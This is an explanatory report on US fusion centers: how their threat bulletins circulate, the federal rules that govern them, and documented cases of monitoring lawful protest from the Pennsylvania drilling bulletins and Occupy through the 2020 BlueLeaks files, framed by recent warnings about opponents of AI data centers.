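# Fusion centers and the monitoring of opposition to AI data centers

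## What fusion centers are and how their warnings circulate

Fusion centers are intelligence hubs run by US states and cities, where police, federal agencies and some private partners share information about threats. Most were set up in the decade after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and there are now about 80. They pass on much of what they learn in intelligence bulletins, short written warnings or assessments for police and other partners. Starting in May 2026, press reports showed that several centers had circulated warnings about critics of artificial intelligence and of data centers, the large computing sites that run AI systems.

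A police chief may see a warning of this kind as an ordinary precaution, while the people it describes may see it as surveillance of lawful political activity. Who is right depends partly on the bulletin and its evidence, but also on how the centers work, what the law lets them record, and about whom.

### Origins, ownership and money

According to Lawfare, a national security publication, the case for fusion centers was that federal agencies had pieces of information about the September 11 plot but failed to connect them. Some state police forces already ran criminal intelligence bureaus. Still, the attacks were the main catalyst for more than 40 state, local and regional centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers* (2008).

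No single law created the network or defined its mission. The federal statute, *Department of Homeland Security State, Local, and Regional Fusion Center Initiative* (2023) in the U.S. Code, directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish partnerships with the centers but does not charter them. States and localities own and operate the centers, and each governor designates the state's centers, as the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) explained in *Fusion Center Locations and Contact Information*. A "primary" center typically serves a whole state, and a "recognized" center typically serves a major urban area. FEMA's *HSGP Appendix* (2023), a federal grant manual, puts the number of centers at 80, while the Atlas of Surveillance puts it at 79 in its entry on the *Orange County Intelligence Assessment Center*.

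Most of the staff are state and local police. They work with people from emergency management and public health agencies, the National Guard, contractors and private companies that the center has chosen, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (2022). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants much tighter limits on the centers, so its account is a critic's, though heavily documented. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group even more hostile to the centers, counts 59 that share premises with a state, county or city police department. DHS and the FBI also post their own people at fusion centers. DHS's intelligence officers work with local analysts, pass information in both directions and advise on writing and distributing reports, according to NACCHO's *Local Health Department and Fusion Center Collaboration for Advancing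 Health Security* (2026), a memo that the association of local health officials prepared with DHS.

Federal money built the centers, but state and local governments now pay most of the cost. Federal grants supplied about a third of the funding in 2017, the most recent year for which the Brennan Center for Justice found published figures. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, based on its reading of a DHS assessment for 2021, puts total spending by all levels of government at more than $400 million a year. Both figures are less certain than they appear, because federal auditors have complained that the way agencies distribute law enforcement grants makes it hard to tell how much money reaches the centers or what it buys. At a House hearing in May 2023, members of both parties asked for more investment in the centers, with cyberthreats among their main reasons, according to Route Fifty's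 *Lawmakers advocate more funds for state fusion centers* (2023).

Fusion centers soon expanded beyond counterterrorism. By 2008, most of the centers contacted by the Government Accountability Office were already combining it with general law enforcement (GAO 2008). The Brennan Center for Justice says the centers did this to recruit partners. Agencies that saw little terrorism in their area had no reason to join a counterterrorism project, so the centers extended their work first to "all crimes" and then, to attract fire services, health departments and companies, to "all hazards". In a 2017 DHS survey, 94 percent of centers placed counterterrorism among their top five priorities, but only 16 percent of their analysts specialized in it. Critical infrastructure was also usually among the top five. With a mission this broad, a dispute over a construction project can come to an analyst's attention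 as possible vandalism, a risk to the power supply or a large crowd at a county meeting, even if nobody has alleged terrorism.

### How a rumor becomes a bulletin

In June 2020, police departments in Maine received a warning that someone was placing piles of bricks around the country for use in riots. The Brennan Center for Justice traced the warning back to a far-right social media account that also spread conspiracy theories. The account blamed the bricks on "Antifa", a loose label for militant anti-fascists. DHS and the FBI put the claim into alerts, which Maine's fusion center sent on to local police. Local officers saw a warning backed by two federal agencies and had no easy way to tell that it was based on an anonymous post.

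Most bulletins start with a tip, a news story, an officer's report, another center's bulletin or something an analyst finds through open-source monitoring, which is the collection of publicly available material such as social media posts, blogs and event notices. The analyst decides whether the item matters to the region, looks for related incidents and writes an assessment. The amount of checking at this stage varies. One center's leader defended sending out unverified material by saying that if staff had to confirm every item independently, "we would be sharing almost no information". This practice can get a warning out before an attack, but it leaves the checking to a patrol officer who has less time and fewer sources than the analyst.

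Analysts writing bulletins about political violence commonly use the term "domestic violent extremist", the federal label for a US-based person who seeks political or social goals through unlawful violence, without direction from a foreign terrorist group. Because the definition requires violence, it does not cover a resident who speaks against data centers at zoning hearings and wants the state to ban them, however heated the speech.

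Bulletins usually concern violence that has not happened yet, so analysts rely on indicators, which are behaviors or events that police should read as signs of a rising threat. Angry posts, growing crowds and calls to stop a project may precede an attack, but they also precede many peaceful campaigns. All of these are First Amendment activity, meaning speech, assembly, petition and other conduct that the US Constitution protects. An officer can learn very little from such an indicator unless something else accompanies it, such as a threat against a particular site.

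Before releasing a bulletin, the center typically marks it "For Official Use Only" or something similar. The label is for unclassified material that recipients should keep from the public and the press, so the people a bulletin describes seldom get a chance to correct it. The label does not guarantee that the contents are accurate.

The bulletin then goes out, often by several routes at once. The largest general channel is DHS's Homeland Security Information Network, which had nearly 150,000 registered users in 2020 across government and private industry. The FBI runs a separate portal for law enforcement, and six regional systems funded by the Justice Department had a total of 157,000 authorized users. Staff also share a good deal of information by email, by phone and in person. The Brennan Center for Justice points out that an FBI bulletin posted on one system can be copied to a second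 and appear on a third inside a fusion center's own report. An analyst who sees the same claim in three reports may think it has been corroborated, without noticing that all three go back to one post. This copying also makes a bad claim hard to withdraw.

### What "tracking" can mean

A headline about a fusion center that "tracked" activists may refer to any of three kinds of record. A bulletin describes a threat and may not name anyone. A suspicious activity report describes an incident of behavior that an officer, a company or a member of the public thought might be linked to terrorism or other crime. A criminal intelligence file covers a particular person or organization that police suspect of a crime.

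The harm from a fusion center's error depends on the type of document. An alarmist bulletin can change how hundreds of officers approach a demonstration. A mistaken suspicious activity report can put one person's name in a federal database, and an inaccurate criminal intelligence file can affect its subject for years.

One event may feed all of them. For example, a security guard might report a stranger photographing the substation beside a new data center. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *A Guide to Criminal Intelligence Policies* (2015), a Justice Department brochure for police, discusses a similar case in which an anonymous caller has seen someone furtively taking pictures of a power plant. Police may put the call in a tip file, but they may not enter it in a criminal intelligence system because the caller has identified neither a suspect nor a definable crime. If the behavior meets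 the separate federal standard, a center may circulate it as a suspicious activity report. An analyst may also mention the episode, without a name, in a bulletin on threats to power supplies.

### The reasonable-suspicion rule

The strictest federal rule, 28 CFR Part 23, applies to the criminal intelligence file. The Justice Department adopted it in 1980 to curb police intelligence units that, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, had long used their files against labor organizers, protest movements and political opponents. Its title in the Code of Federal Regulations is *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies* (2009).

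Under Part 23, an agency may keep criminal intelligence on a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime and the information is relevant to that crime. Reasonable suspicion means enough facts to give a trained officer a basis to believe there is "a reasonable possibility" that the person is involved in a definable criminal activity. It requires more than a hunch but less than the probable cause needed for an arrest.

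Political, religious and social views, associations and activities get extra protection. An agency may record those of a person or group only if they relate directly to crime and the subject is under reasonable suspicion. In an example from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, police arrest a man for drug offenses and believe he belongs to an antigovernment group. The agency may enter his name in the database but not the group's, because the group has no part in the drug dealing.

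Other provisions allow records to be shared only with people who have both a need and a right to know the information for police work. The agency must delete each record within five years unless it reviews the case and finds that the suspicion still holds. Operators must also promise not to harass anyone or interfere with lawful political activity.

When the Justice Department revised the rule in 1993, one respondent proposed a looser standard that would only require a file to be necessary and relevant to an agency's lawful purposes. The Office of Justice Programs rejected the proposal in its *1993 Revision and Commentary* because the information could circulate nationwide while the people in it had no access to challenge it. The same concern could apply to a bulletin about a protest movement, but the regulation does not cover such bulletins.

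Part 23 binds only agencies that use money from the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968 to operate an intelligence system. Even a salary or a piece of software paid for with that money brings the system under the rule, and a violation can lead to a fine of up to $10,000. The Bureau of Justice Assistance recommends that all other agencies follow the same practice, but they face no fine if they don't.

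Part 23 also applies only to criminal intelligence records that meet its criteria and that agencies share through such a system, according to the National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. It does not cover case files, arrest records, tips or suspicious activity reports.

### A lower bar for suspicious activity

Frontline officers collect suspicious activity reports, and analysts at fusion centers vet them under a separate standard. According to Courthouse News, the analysts ask whether the conduct matches one of 16 defined behaviors and whether it has a potential link to terrorism. Reports that pass go to police across the country through eGuardian, a database run by the FBI. The federal government launched the nationwide reporting program in 2007, adopted the current kind of standard in 2009 and revised it in 2015.

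Some of the behaviors, such as sabotage or a break-in, are crimes, but others are things people do every day. Training slides from Crime Stoppers USA (2018) list photography, observation, asking for information and acquiring expertise among the activities that need additional facts before they count as suspicious. This rule goes back to a memo in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2009) wrote that officers should not report activities that the First Amendment generally protects unless "articulable facts and circumstances" support the suspicion. The office also ruled out race, ethnicity, national origin and religion as grounds for suspicion, except as part of a description of a specific suspect.

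The threshold is still lower than Part 23's, since a report need only be "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or related crime. Wiley Gill and other US citizens who had been the subjects of such reports but were not charged with a crime sued the Justice Department, arguing that the standard evaded Part 23 and branded innocent people as potential terrorists. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in *Gill et al v. Department of Justice et al* (2017) that both sides agreed "reasonably indicative" is a lower standard than reasonable suspicion.

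The government argued that the two rules govern different things, and that agencies must be able to compare scattered observations before those observations amount to suspicion of anyone. The court agreed, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the judgment in *Gill v. DOJ* in 2019. Because the plaintiffs had sued under administrative law, the court asked only whether the agencies had followed the proper procedure and adequately explained their choice. Neither ruling found that the standard balances safety and privacy well.

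Of about 100,000 suspicious activity reports that entered the program between 2010 and 2017, DHS judged that roughly a third had a link to terrorism. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, only 2.3 percent furthered an FBI investigation or involved someone on the terrorist watch list. The existence of a report about a protester or a data center is therefore weak evidence of a plot. The low rate does not by itself discredit the program, since most of what a tip line is meant to collect turns out to be nothing.

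### Rules for a bulletin that names no one

Part 23 almost certainly does not cover a bulletin that warns of possible sabotage at data centers, describes local opposition to them in general terms and identifies no individual. The National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center excludes from Part 23 both tips and "other types of information or intelligence" that agencies gather and share, and a bulletin with no suspect contains nothing that would need a criminal intelligence record.

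The Office of Justice Programs wrote in 1993 that analysis drawn from unvetted bulk data may not be stored or distributed in an intelligence system until someone determines that it meets the criteria for entry. This restriction concerns what goes into the criminal intelligence database. A critic could argue that it covers an assessment built from a sweep of social media, but a center can send a bulletin by email or over the Homeland Security Information Network, where the Brennan Center for Justice found virtually no limits on what kinds of information users may post.

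Part 23 protects groups as well as individuals, but only within criminal intelligence systems. An agency would break the rule if it entered a lawful campaign group in such a system as a suspect, but probably not if it mentioned the group's rally in a situational bulletin.

The standard for suspicious activity reports does not fill the gap either. It requires articulable facts, but only for reports of observed behavior. If an analyst cites one of these reports in a bulletin, the report should have met that standard, but the analyst's own conclusions about a movement do not have to.

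The remaining protections are weaker. The First Amendment binds every government agency, but people whom a bulletin does not name will find it hard to show a court that it injured them. State law may add some protection. Each center in the reporting program must also have a privacy policy, which the Nationwide SAR Initiative (2012) expected it to publish. But these policies mostly cover personal information, and a bulletin without names contains little of that. In 2013 DHS's civil rights office recommended, but could not require, that the centers adopt protections comparable to Part 23. This would have brought the ban on recording political views closer to their everyday work.

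Legal safeguards are stronger for documents that are more specific about a suspect and a crime, so the vaguest warnings, about whole movements, are subject to the fewest federal rules.

### Who answers for the centers

Responsibility for fusion centers is divided among state, local and federal bodies. A governor designates the center, and a state or local agency usually runs it. DHS contributes officers, data systems and part of the money. The Justice Department enforces Part 23 through its grants, and the FBI controls eGuardian. Each body can answer for its own role, but none has the job of checking whether the bulletins are accurate or fair.

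DHS has presented the centers' independence from federal partners as a strength that gives them a distinct view of threats in their own area. But the Brennan Center for Justice's *Federalism as a Check on Abuses by Federal Law Enforcement* (2025) reports that the federal government denies owning or controlling the centers, while state legislators often lack the access, staff and expertise to supervise them. DHS reviews the centers each year, but the review relies on self-reported information and looks mainly at whether they have the required policies.

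States own the fusion centers, so they can set conditions, demand audits or cut budgets without federal approval, but few have done so. Outside oversight has also been rare. A Senate subcommittee investigated the network in 2012. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, over the next decade the public learned about the centers' failings almost entirely from leaks, journalists and open-records requests.

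## From the first centers to 2019: early monitoring of protest and the first official reviews

Official reports on lawful protest came to light while states were still setting up many of the centers. In 2006 the *Los Angeles Times* obtained files in which California's Office of Homeland Security had described political demonstrations around the state. One was a rally against seal hunting outside a Canadian consulate in San Francisco, and another was a demonstration in Walnut Creek where government officials spoke against the war in Iraq. Both cases appear in *Spying on First Amendment Activity* (2012), a list by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy group.

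The California files came from a state homeland security office, not a fusion center, but fusion centers were also under pressure to look further ahead. In 2007 the Congressional Research Service doubted that any center had yet moved from reacting to events to preventing them. According to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, the same study noted that a more proactive approach was already raising questions about civil liberties. The two concerns are hard to separate because analysts trying to prevent crime have to look at people who have not committed any, and most people at a protest will never commit a crime there.

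### Pennsylvania's drilling bulletins

In August 2010, an anti-terrorism bulletin in Pennsylvania listed upcoming hearings on natural gas drilling in the Marcellus Shale, a rock formation under much of the state. Companies extract the gas by fracking, or pumping fluid underground to crack the rock. Most of the hearings were public, and the bulletin noted that anti-drilling activists would attend, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rendell appalled by state's tracking of activists* (2010).

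Pennsylvania had its own fusion center, but the state's Office of Homeland Security commissioned this bulletin from a private firm, the Institute of Terrorism Research and Response. According to an explanation on the bulletin's last page, reproduced in ProPublica's *Pa. Governor Apologizes for Tracking Enviro Extremists, but Questions Remain*, the firm made the document specifically for that office, in support of a national plan for protecting infrastructure.

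Police and gas companies drilling in the Marcellus Shale received the bulletins, Gilliland (2010) reported in *Documents Show Homeland Security Tracks Anti-Drill Groups* for the Harrisburg *Patriot-News*. Gilliland described them as weekly, while the Charity & Security Network, a group that defends nonprofits, put the rate at three a week. The gas companies were on the list because of several acts of vandalism at drilling sites, according to CBS News' *Gov. Apologizes for Terror Bulletins on Protests*. The companies had an obvious interest in hearing about vandalism, but a calendar of public hearings would help them only if something connected the people at the hearings to the damage.

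Other entries had even less to do with infrastructure. The bulletins covered a candlelight vigil against the oil company BP, a gay and lesbian festival, and a rally supporting the education policy of Governor Ed Rendell, whose administration was paying for the bulletins. "Tell me, what critical infrastructure does the gay and lesbian PrideFest threaten?" Rendell asked.

At first, when the *Patriot-News* broke the story, Rendell's spokesman defended the bulletins, saying the state had a duty to alert police, local officials and potential victims to possible problems, according to emptywheel's blog post *When Political Activism Gets Treated as Potential Terrorism* (2010). On September 14 Rendell apologized and ended the $125,000 contract. He called the information useless to police and said distributing it violated constitutional rights. He also claimed to have learned of the contract from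 the newspaper, according to The Rural Blog's *Pa. homeland security watching anti-drilling groups* (2010), although his staff had known about the bulletin since the week before.

Rendell said the state's homeland security director, James Powers, would keep his job. Powers acknowledged that someone had monitored the web traffic of anti-drilling groups but would not say whether it was state employees or the contractor. He denied that the state was tracking the groups.

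Ending the contract dealt with only part of the problem. Citing ProPublica, Gramlich (2010) noted in *Pa. Ordeal Raises New Questions About States' Info-Gathering* that the description of anti-drilling activists as "environmental extremists" had come from the FBI, not the firm. A governor can cancel a state contract but has no power over a federal label that other states' analysts may also be using.

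### Occupy in Boston, Washington and elsewhere

Fusion centers produced much of the record on Occupy, a movement that set up protest camps in many American cities in the fall of 2011 to oppose the power of banks and the wealthy. Lawyers at the Partnership for Civil Justice Fund, which represented Occupy participants, used freedom of information requests to obtain about 4,000 pages of emails and reports. They gave the pages to The New York Times, which published *Officials Cast Wide Net in Monitoring Occupy Protests* in 2014. Most of the material came from social media, public announcements and police officers' reports. The pages contained no evidence that anyone had intercepted calls or emails.

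Boston's fusion center, the Boston Regional Intelligence Center, was among the most active. It issued scores of bulletins listing hundreds of events, including a food drive, a protest against irresponsible lending, several classes in yoga and spirituality, and talks by the linguist Noam Chomsky and by an ACLU official. In some bulletins, the center asked whether a man due to speak at a teach-in was "a known/respected figure within the anarchist movement", apparently because he had written a film about Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed in 1927.

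The Boston files covered opponents of the Keystone XL oil pipeline in the same way. One entry described a sit-in against the pipeline that the environmentalist Bill McKibben had organized near the White House, where police arrested him but he was not charged. The entry included nothing about a threat in Boston.

Some of the monitoring had an ordinary purpose. On September 30, 2011, a DHS official at the Boston center wrote that about 700 people would probably join a march and about 100 would stay to camp. Police commanders need such estimates to manage traffic and decide how many officers to send. Marsha Catron, a DHS spokeswoman, defended the centers by saying they help police and emergency workers protect people at large public events. She added that agencies receiving DHS grants must follow guidelines against collecting information "solely" to monitor protected activity. The word "solely"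 allows broad monitoring because a center can cite public safety for almost any gathering, though it is hard to see how public safety justified monitoring a yoga class.

Just before Thanksgiving 2011, the head of the Washington police department's intelligence fusion division circulated a 31-page report by the International Council of Shopping Centers, a trade association. The division head wanted a one-page version to acquaint commanders with "the potential threat". The report's list of specific known threats included people at malls who carried scissors and offered to cut up shoppers' credit cards, and people who had pledged online not to shop on the day after Thanksgiving. Cathy Lanier, then Washington's police chief, later said none of it amounted to a threat, though she could see its use in planning. The retailers had a commercial reason to treat a boycott as a danger, and police circulated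 that judgment with the report.

The Partnership for Civil Justice Fund's *Exposed* calls all this a sprawling, nationwide surveillance effort and demands an end to the centers, but its own documents are more mixed. A center in Nevada regularly sent out reports on protests in more than a dozen cities, many of them uneventful. Delaware's center had "distanced itself from the movement", one of its intelligence officers explained in an email, because of the First Amendment and because it had seen no crime. Both centers had the same federal partners and operated under the same national guidelines, so the difference came largely from local choices.

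In a memo, a senior privacy analyst at DHS advised colleagues not to pass on centers' requests for information about Occupy without strong guidance that most of the protest was constitutionally protected. The analyst warned that doing otherwise might look like an attempt to get around the rules. The memo made an exception for people who used the protests as cover for illegal or suspicious behavior. *Compromised Trust* (Craven, Monahan and Regan, 2015), a study of the centers' relations with the public, quotes the memo but also points to later releases in which other DHS and FBI officials were monitoring the protests themselves.

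### Arizona and the "face sheet"

Phoenix police went beyond listing events by collecting information on particular people and sending in an officer under a false identity. Much of the evidence comes from Beau Hodai's 2013 report *Dissent or Terror*, from DBA Press and the Center for Media and Democracy, a group critical of corporate influence. The report is based on thousands of pages of police and counterterrorism records.

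In October 2011 a Phoenix police officer began attending Occupy planning meetings, posing as a homeless man who had once been active in anarchist movements in Mexico. The officer reported to a police sergeant, who passed the information to Arizona's fusion center. An analyst at the center monitored Facebook pages and blogs and sent out daily updates on the movement. The police also gave the analyst logs of people who had been warned, cited or arrested at Occupy events, mostly for breaking a city ordinance against "urban camping". The logs included home addresses and social security numbers.

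The largest protest was aimed at a meeting of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organization of state lawmakers that also has corporate members. Before the meeting, the analyst made a "face sheet" with photographs of 24 "persons of interest", which the center gave to police and to security officers ALEC had hired. In an email, the analyst distinguished groups that might merely protest, including Occupy Phoenix, from anarchists who, the analyst wrote, had used violent tactics at ALEC meetings in other states.

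That was a legitimate reason to prepare for trouble, and the analyst was right to separate the groups. But it did not by itself justify putting any particular person on the face sheet, which would take evidence about that person. The protests turned out to be nonviolent. Police used pepper spray on several demonstrators and arrested several for trespassing or crossing a police line. Only one of those arrested for trespassing was on the sheet. The center kept monitoring the movement afterward.

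Phoenix police maintained that they had only been keeping order, according to Phoenix New Times' *Inside the Phoenix PD's Use of Federal Anti-Terrorism Resources*. At an earlier Occupy protest, they had arrested 45 people, including a former state senator, in a park after closing time.

The officials whom Craven and colleagues interviewed in 2012 described a very different practice. They agreed that protest was protected and said they gathered information only where they saw a risk to public safety. One director said that if a protest was just free speech, "there's absolutely nothing we want to do with it". The interviewees are anonymous, so the contrast does not prove that any one of them misdescribed their own center. Thirty-one centers and police agencies answered an Arizona request for information about Occupy, but the researchers could not tell how closely each had been watching, and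 they acknowledge that spying on protesters may not have been widespread.

### The Senate investigation of 2012

On October 3, 2012, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the most thorough official review of the period, after a two-year bipartisan inquiry initiated by its senior Republican, Tom Coburn. The investigators wanted to know what the federal government was getting for the money it spent on fusion centers, and their review had little to do with protest.

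Their main sample was 610 draft intelligence reports that DHS personnel prepared from fusion center information between April 1, 2009 and April 30, 2010. DHS never published 188 of the drafts, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking rules on privacy and civil liberties. Of the 386 unclassified reports it published, only 94 had some connection to terrorism.

The subcommittee found no case in which a center had made a "clear and unique" contribution that helped catch a terrorist or stop a plot. According to The Washington Times (2012), the subcommittee also found that two internal government reviews had identified weaknesses at most of the centers they examined, while DHS leaders kept telling Congress that the program was a success. DHS could not establish how much it had spent, and its estimates of federal support since 2003 ranged from $289 million to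 $1.4 billion. The San Diego center had bought 55 flat-screen televisions for watching the news, described as "open-source monitoring".

The sample is a limited guide to protest bulletins because it consisted of reports meant for federal intelligence agencies, and DHS reviewers in Washington could reject the bad ones. A bulletin that a center writes for local police does not need to pass that review. The 188 rejected drafts are therefore evidence of poor reporting, but also of a check that worked at least some of the time and that many of the centers' own products lacked.

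DHS called the report "out of date, inaccurate and misleading", saying it relied on limited data from two or three years earlier and described problems the department had already fixed. Coburn replied that DHS had obstructed the inquiry throughout, which an unnamed DHS official denied. Two days after the report came out, DHS accused the investigators of refusing to look at relevant intelligence, in a statement quoted in Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel’s criticisms* (2012).

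The chairmen of both homeland security committees in Congress also defended the centers. Joe Lieberman, whose Senate committee included the subcommittee, credited the centers with hundreds of tips and leads behind current FBI investigations. He also faulted the investigators for reading only the raw reports and not the finished intelligence that analysts in Washington had made from them. Peter King, the House chairman, said the report painted "with too broad a brush". Eight associations of police, state officials and fusion centers protested that the investigators misunderstood the federal role in centers that states and localities own.

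Mike Sena, president of the National Fusion Center Association, complained that the investigators had made only one visit, to a center in Washington in 2010 (Clark, *States Defend Counterterrorism 'Fusion Centers' After Harsh Senate Report*). Thomas O'Reilly, a former director of the federal suspicious activity reporting program, considered it unrealistic to judge the centers on counterterrorism alone. He compared them to Interstate 95, which the government built to run from Maine to Florida but local drivers use for short trips.

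One dispute concerned Najibullah Zazi, who drove from Colorado to New York in 2009 with a plan to bomb the subway. The subcommittee doubted that Colorado's fusion center had helped much, since a state patrol officer had done most of the tracking. Jim Davis, who ran the FBI's Denver office at the time, insisted that the center had played a significant role. Both could be right, because the subcommittee applied a demanding test of a "clear and unique" contribution, and a center may help an investigation without doing something nobody else could have done.

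The criticism about old data has some merit, since the sample ended more than two years before publication. But the Occupy bulletins date from late 2011 and 2012, after both the sample period and the time when DHS claimed to have fixed the problems. Even if the department had improved its own reports by then, centers in Boston and Phoenix were still circulating material about lawful politics. Few of the published replies addressed this, and they mostly discussed whether the centers helped catch terrorists. Dansky (2012), writing for the ACLU in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, disputed the committee's defense.

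### The Brennan Center's survey of local police

A year after the Senate report, the Brennan Center for Justice examined the rules under which police gather information. *National Security and Local Police* (Price, 2013) covered 16 large police departments, the 19 fusion centers that work with them, and the local Joint Terrorism Task Forces, FBI-led teams of investigators from many agencies. The study lists 12 task forces, although Common Dreams (2013) reported 14. Price and colleagues used public records requests, budgets and audits, visited centers in New York and California, and interviewed dozens of officials and community leaders.

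They chose departments likely to be heavily involved in counterterrorism, judging by the number of terrorism prosecutions in the area, the size of the local Muslim community and the history of police intelligence work. Because the sample was not random, the results reveal a good deal about big-city policing but cannot be generalized to the country's roughly 14,600 state and local police agencies.

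Price called the system "organized chaos". About half of the departments required reasonable suspicion of a crime before officers could create an intelligence file, and the others had looser or conflicting rules. Seven of the 16 had formally joined the national program for suspicious activity reports. Houston's definition of suspicious activity covered any person or event that an officer or supervisor considered suspicious, while the Los Angeles list included taking notes and looking through binoculars. When departments with such different standards feed the same network, an analyst in another state cannot easily tell which standard a report met.

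The regional fusion center in Los Angeles found that only 2 percent of the city police department's suspicious activity reports from 2008 to 2010 had an explainable connection to terrorism. The department still kept all but 66 of the 2,734 reports.

Price proposed making reasonable suspicion the common standard for intelligence files. Price argued that the rule would only stop officers from building or sharing intelligence files that were not based on a suspected crime, and that they could still follow up tips and respond to emergencies. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department already followed this standard, and its guidelines barred officers from collecting information about people's political or religious views unless those views related directly to a crime.

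In a 2012 survey of fusion center staff that Price cites, only 28 percent named counterterrorism as their most important activity, which also helps explain why analysts were reading about food drives. Milton Nenneman, a Sacramento police lieutenant who had studied the centers with DHS funding, concluded that there was not enough terrorism to keep a center busy, and that analysts who worked on nothing else would lose their skills and interest. A large protest movement gave them something else to write about, and plenty of material was free online.

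The federal government could have attached stricter conditions to its grants. Federal officials argued that the Constitution prevented them from directly commanding state agencies, but Price pointed out that they had made little use of grant money as leverage.

Later federal reviews concentrated on how well the centers functioned. The House Homeland Security Committee's *McCaul, King Release Report on National Network of Fusion Centers* (2013) announced a staff study of the network that House Republicans published in July 2013. GAO, Congress's audit agency, then examined federal support for the centers and interviewed people at 10 of the 78. It described annual DHS assessments of whether centers could receive, analyze and distribute threat information. A center could do well on that measure by distributing bulletins efficiently, even if the bulletins were poor. In November 2017 another House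 staff review, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Advancing the Homeland Security Information Sharing Environment* (2017), grouped its key recommendations under six headings, none of which mentioned privacy or the monitoring of protest: strategies and guidelines, federal funding, federal resources, analysis, outreach, and access to federal information.

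## 2020 to 2024: leaked files, a whistleblower and attempts at reform

The reviews of the 2010s depended on government agencies for most of their records. In June 2020, Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that publishes leaked documents, released BlueLeaks, a hacked archive that let outsiders read police and fusion center files without requesting them from agencies. A month earlier, George Loder, a Maine state trooper, had sued, alleging that the state's fusion center kept unlawful records on residents. The leak and the lawsuit led to a dispute in the Maine legislature that lasted until 2026.

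### What BlueLeaks contained

BlueLeaks held 269 gigabytes of data from 251 websites. Some of the sites belonged to police academies, drug enforcement programs and clubs for retired officers, but most of the data came from fusion centers, according to The Intercept's *Hack of 251 Law Enforcement Websites Exposes Personal Data of 700,000 Cops* (2020). A source who identified with Anonymous, a loose hacking collective, supplied the data. All the sites ran on the same badly secured software from Netsential, a Houston web company, so a hacker who got into one could easily get into the rest. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) obtained an internal analysis in which the National Fusion Center Association confirmed that the files were genuine. The hack also exposed personal details of witnesses, victims and about 700,000 police officers.

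Most of the BlueLeaks documents date from 2007 to mid-June 2020. The latest cover the first weeks of protest after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, on May 25, 2020. The files included tips as officers had typed them, federal alerts, and the bulletins and mass emails that the centers sent out, so a reader could often compare a warning with its source. A public records request, by contrast, usually produces only what an agency agrees to release, often with parts blacked out.

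An FBI report recorded a source's warning of a possible "Antifa" car bomb attack on the National Guard, along with an analyst's doubts about the warning. The Brennan Center, citing reporting by the *Minnesota Reformer*, says Minnesota's fusion center removed those doubts and presented the threat as definite, though no such attack took place.

The archive also held more than 1,200 suspicious activity reports. One began when a political science student in Oregon wrote to a California law firm asking whether it would represent arrested protesters for free. A lawyer who received the message forwarded it anonymously to the Marin County district attorney, with a furious letter calling the student a terrorist. An investigator there filed a report with the Northern California fusion center under the heading "Radicalization/Extremism", writing that the student appeared to belong to Antifa. The only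 support for this was the lawyer's letter and the student's message.

### Twice-daily protest lists in Northern California

The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center's files cover 13 days of the protests, up to June 6. The Intercept found that more than half of the mass emails the center sent in that time concerned the protests. From May 31, at 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. every day, the center emailed a list of upcoming events to more than 14,000 subscribers, most of them local police officers. It sent the lists through a program meant to keep subscribers informed about terrorism.

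The June 5 evening list had 46 events for the next day and 36 for later dates, including the "SF Kids Peace March". The first of these emails warned that some of the events involved planned looting, vandalism and threats of violence. But the Brennan Center says the fusion center's warnings about the rallies contained no specific threat information. An officer assigned to the children's march could not tell whether the warning applied to it.

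The center also forwarded federal alerts. In one, the FBI warned of a danger to police supporters, citing a tweet in which a Long Beach anarchist group urged people to destroy pro-police flags. The tweet had four retweets and 26 likes.

Local police sent the center 21 suspicious activity reports about unrest during those 13 days. Most were about upcoming protests or social media posts on looting. A campus officer filed one, again under "Radicalization/Extremism", about a talk on the Black experience at San Jose State University. Two other reports were about the kind of threat the system is meant for. They described people who had threatened to shoot protesters, including a man who told a state employee that he had several firearms.

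Mike Sena, who had defended fusion centers after the 2012 Senate report, ran the Northern California center. He told The Intercept that his staff identified where people would gather so they could pass on any threats to those events. Two days before the lists began, a gunman had killed a security guard at the federal building in Oakland. Sena believed the lists had stopped once the known suspects were in custody.

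After that killing, the center had good reason to worry about attacks on police or crowds. But the man prosecutors charged was a far-right extremist who, according to the FBI, had come to Oakland to kill police officers. Police need to know where a march is to protect it, but that doesn't require sending the details to 14,000 officers across the region alongside a warning about looting. The work also led the center to postpone a class on getting evidence from suspects' phones, for which 356 people had registered.

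Vasudha Talla, an ACLU lawyer, called the lists constitutionally suspect because the center had no reasonable suspicion about any of the events. That is a serious objection under the First Amendment, but Part 23 probably did not cover a list of events that named no suspect.

### An online festival in Austin

The best-known example from Austin is a pair of bulletins that the Austin Regional Intelligence Center, which the city's police run, issued in June and July 2020. The Intercept obtained them separately from BlueLeaks, which came from an earlier hack, and the police confirmed they were genuine. In the bulletins, the Austin Chronicle counted 24 events connected to Black Lives Matter, the movement against racism and police violence, and two in support of the police.

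One of the 24 was "Stay Black and Live", an online festival for Juneteenth, the holiday that marks the end of slavery in the United States. A city museum streamed music, spoken-word performances and a presentation by a council member. According to a heading on each bulletin, the center reported only on activities where someone might use inflammatory rhetoric to instigate violence. None of the listed events featured such rhetoric, and the center consistently wrote that the protests would probably be peaceful.

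The center's deputy director, Ron Phillips, replied that people frequently make threats online, so the center tries to ensure the safety of any event it knows about, virtual or not. But a bulletin that identifies no threat gives police nothing to act on, even if someone could threaten a streamed festival. Peter Steffensen, a civil rights lawyer on the center's privacy committee, argued that the center should have to point to a specific and imminent danger. He said he couldn't think of anything that would be off limits if police could monitor this festival.

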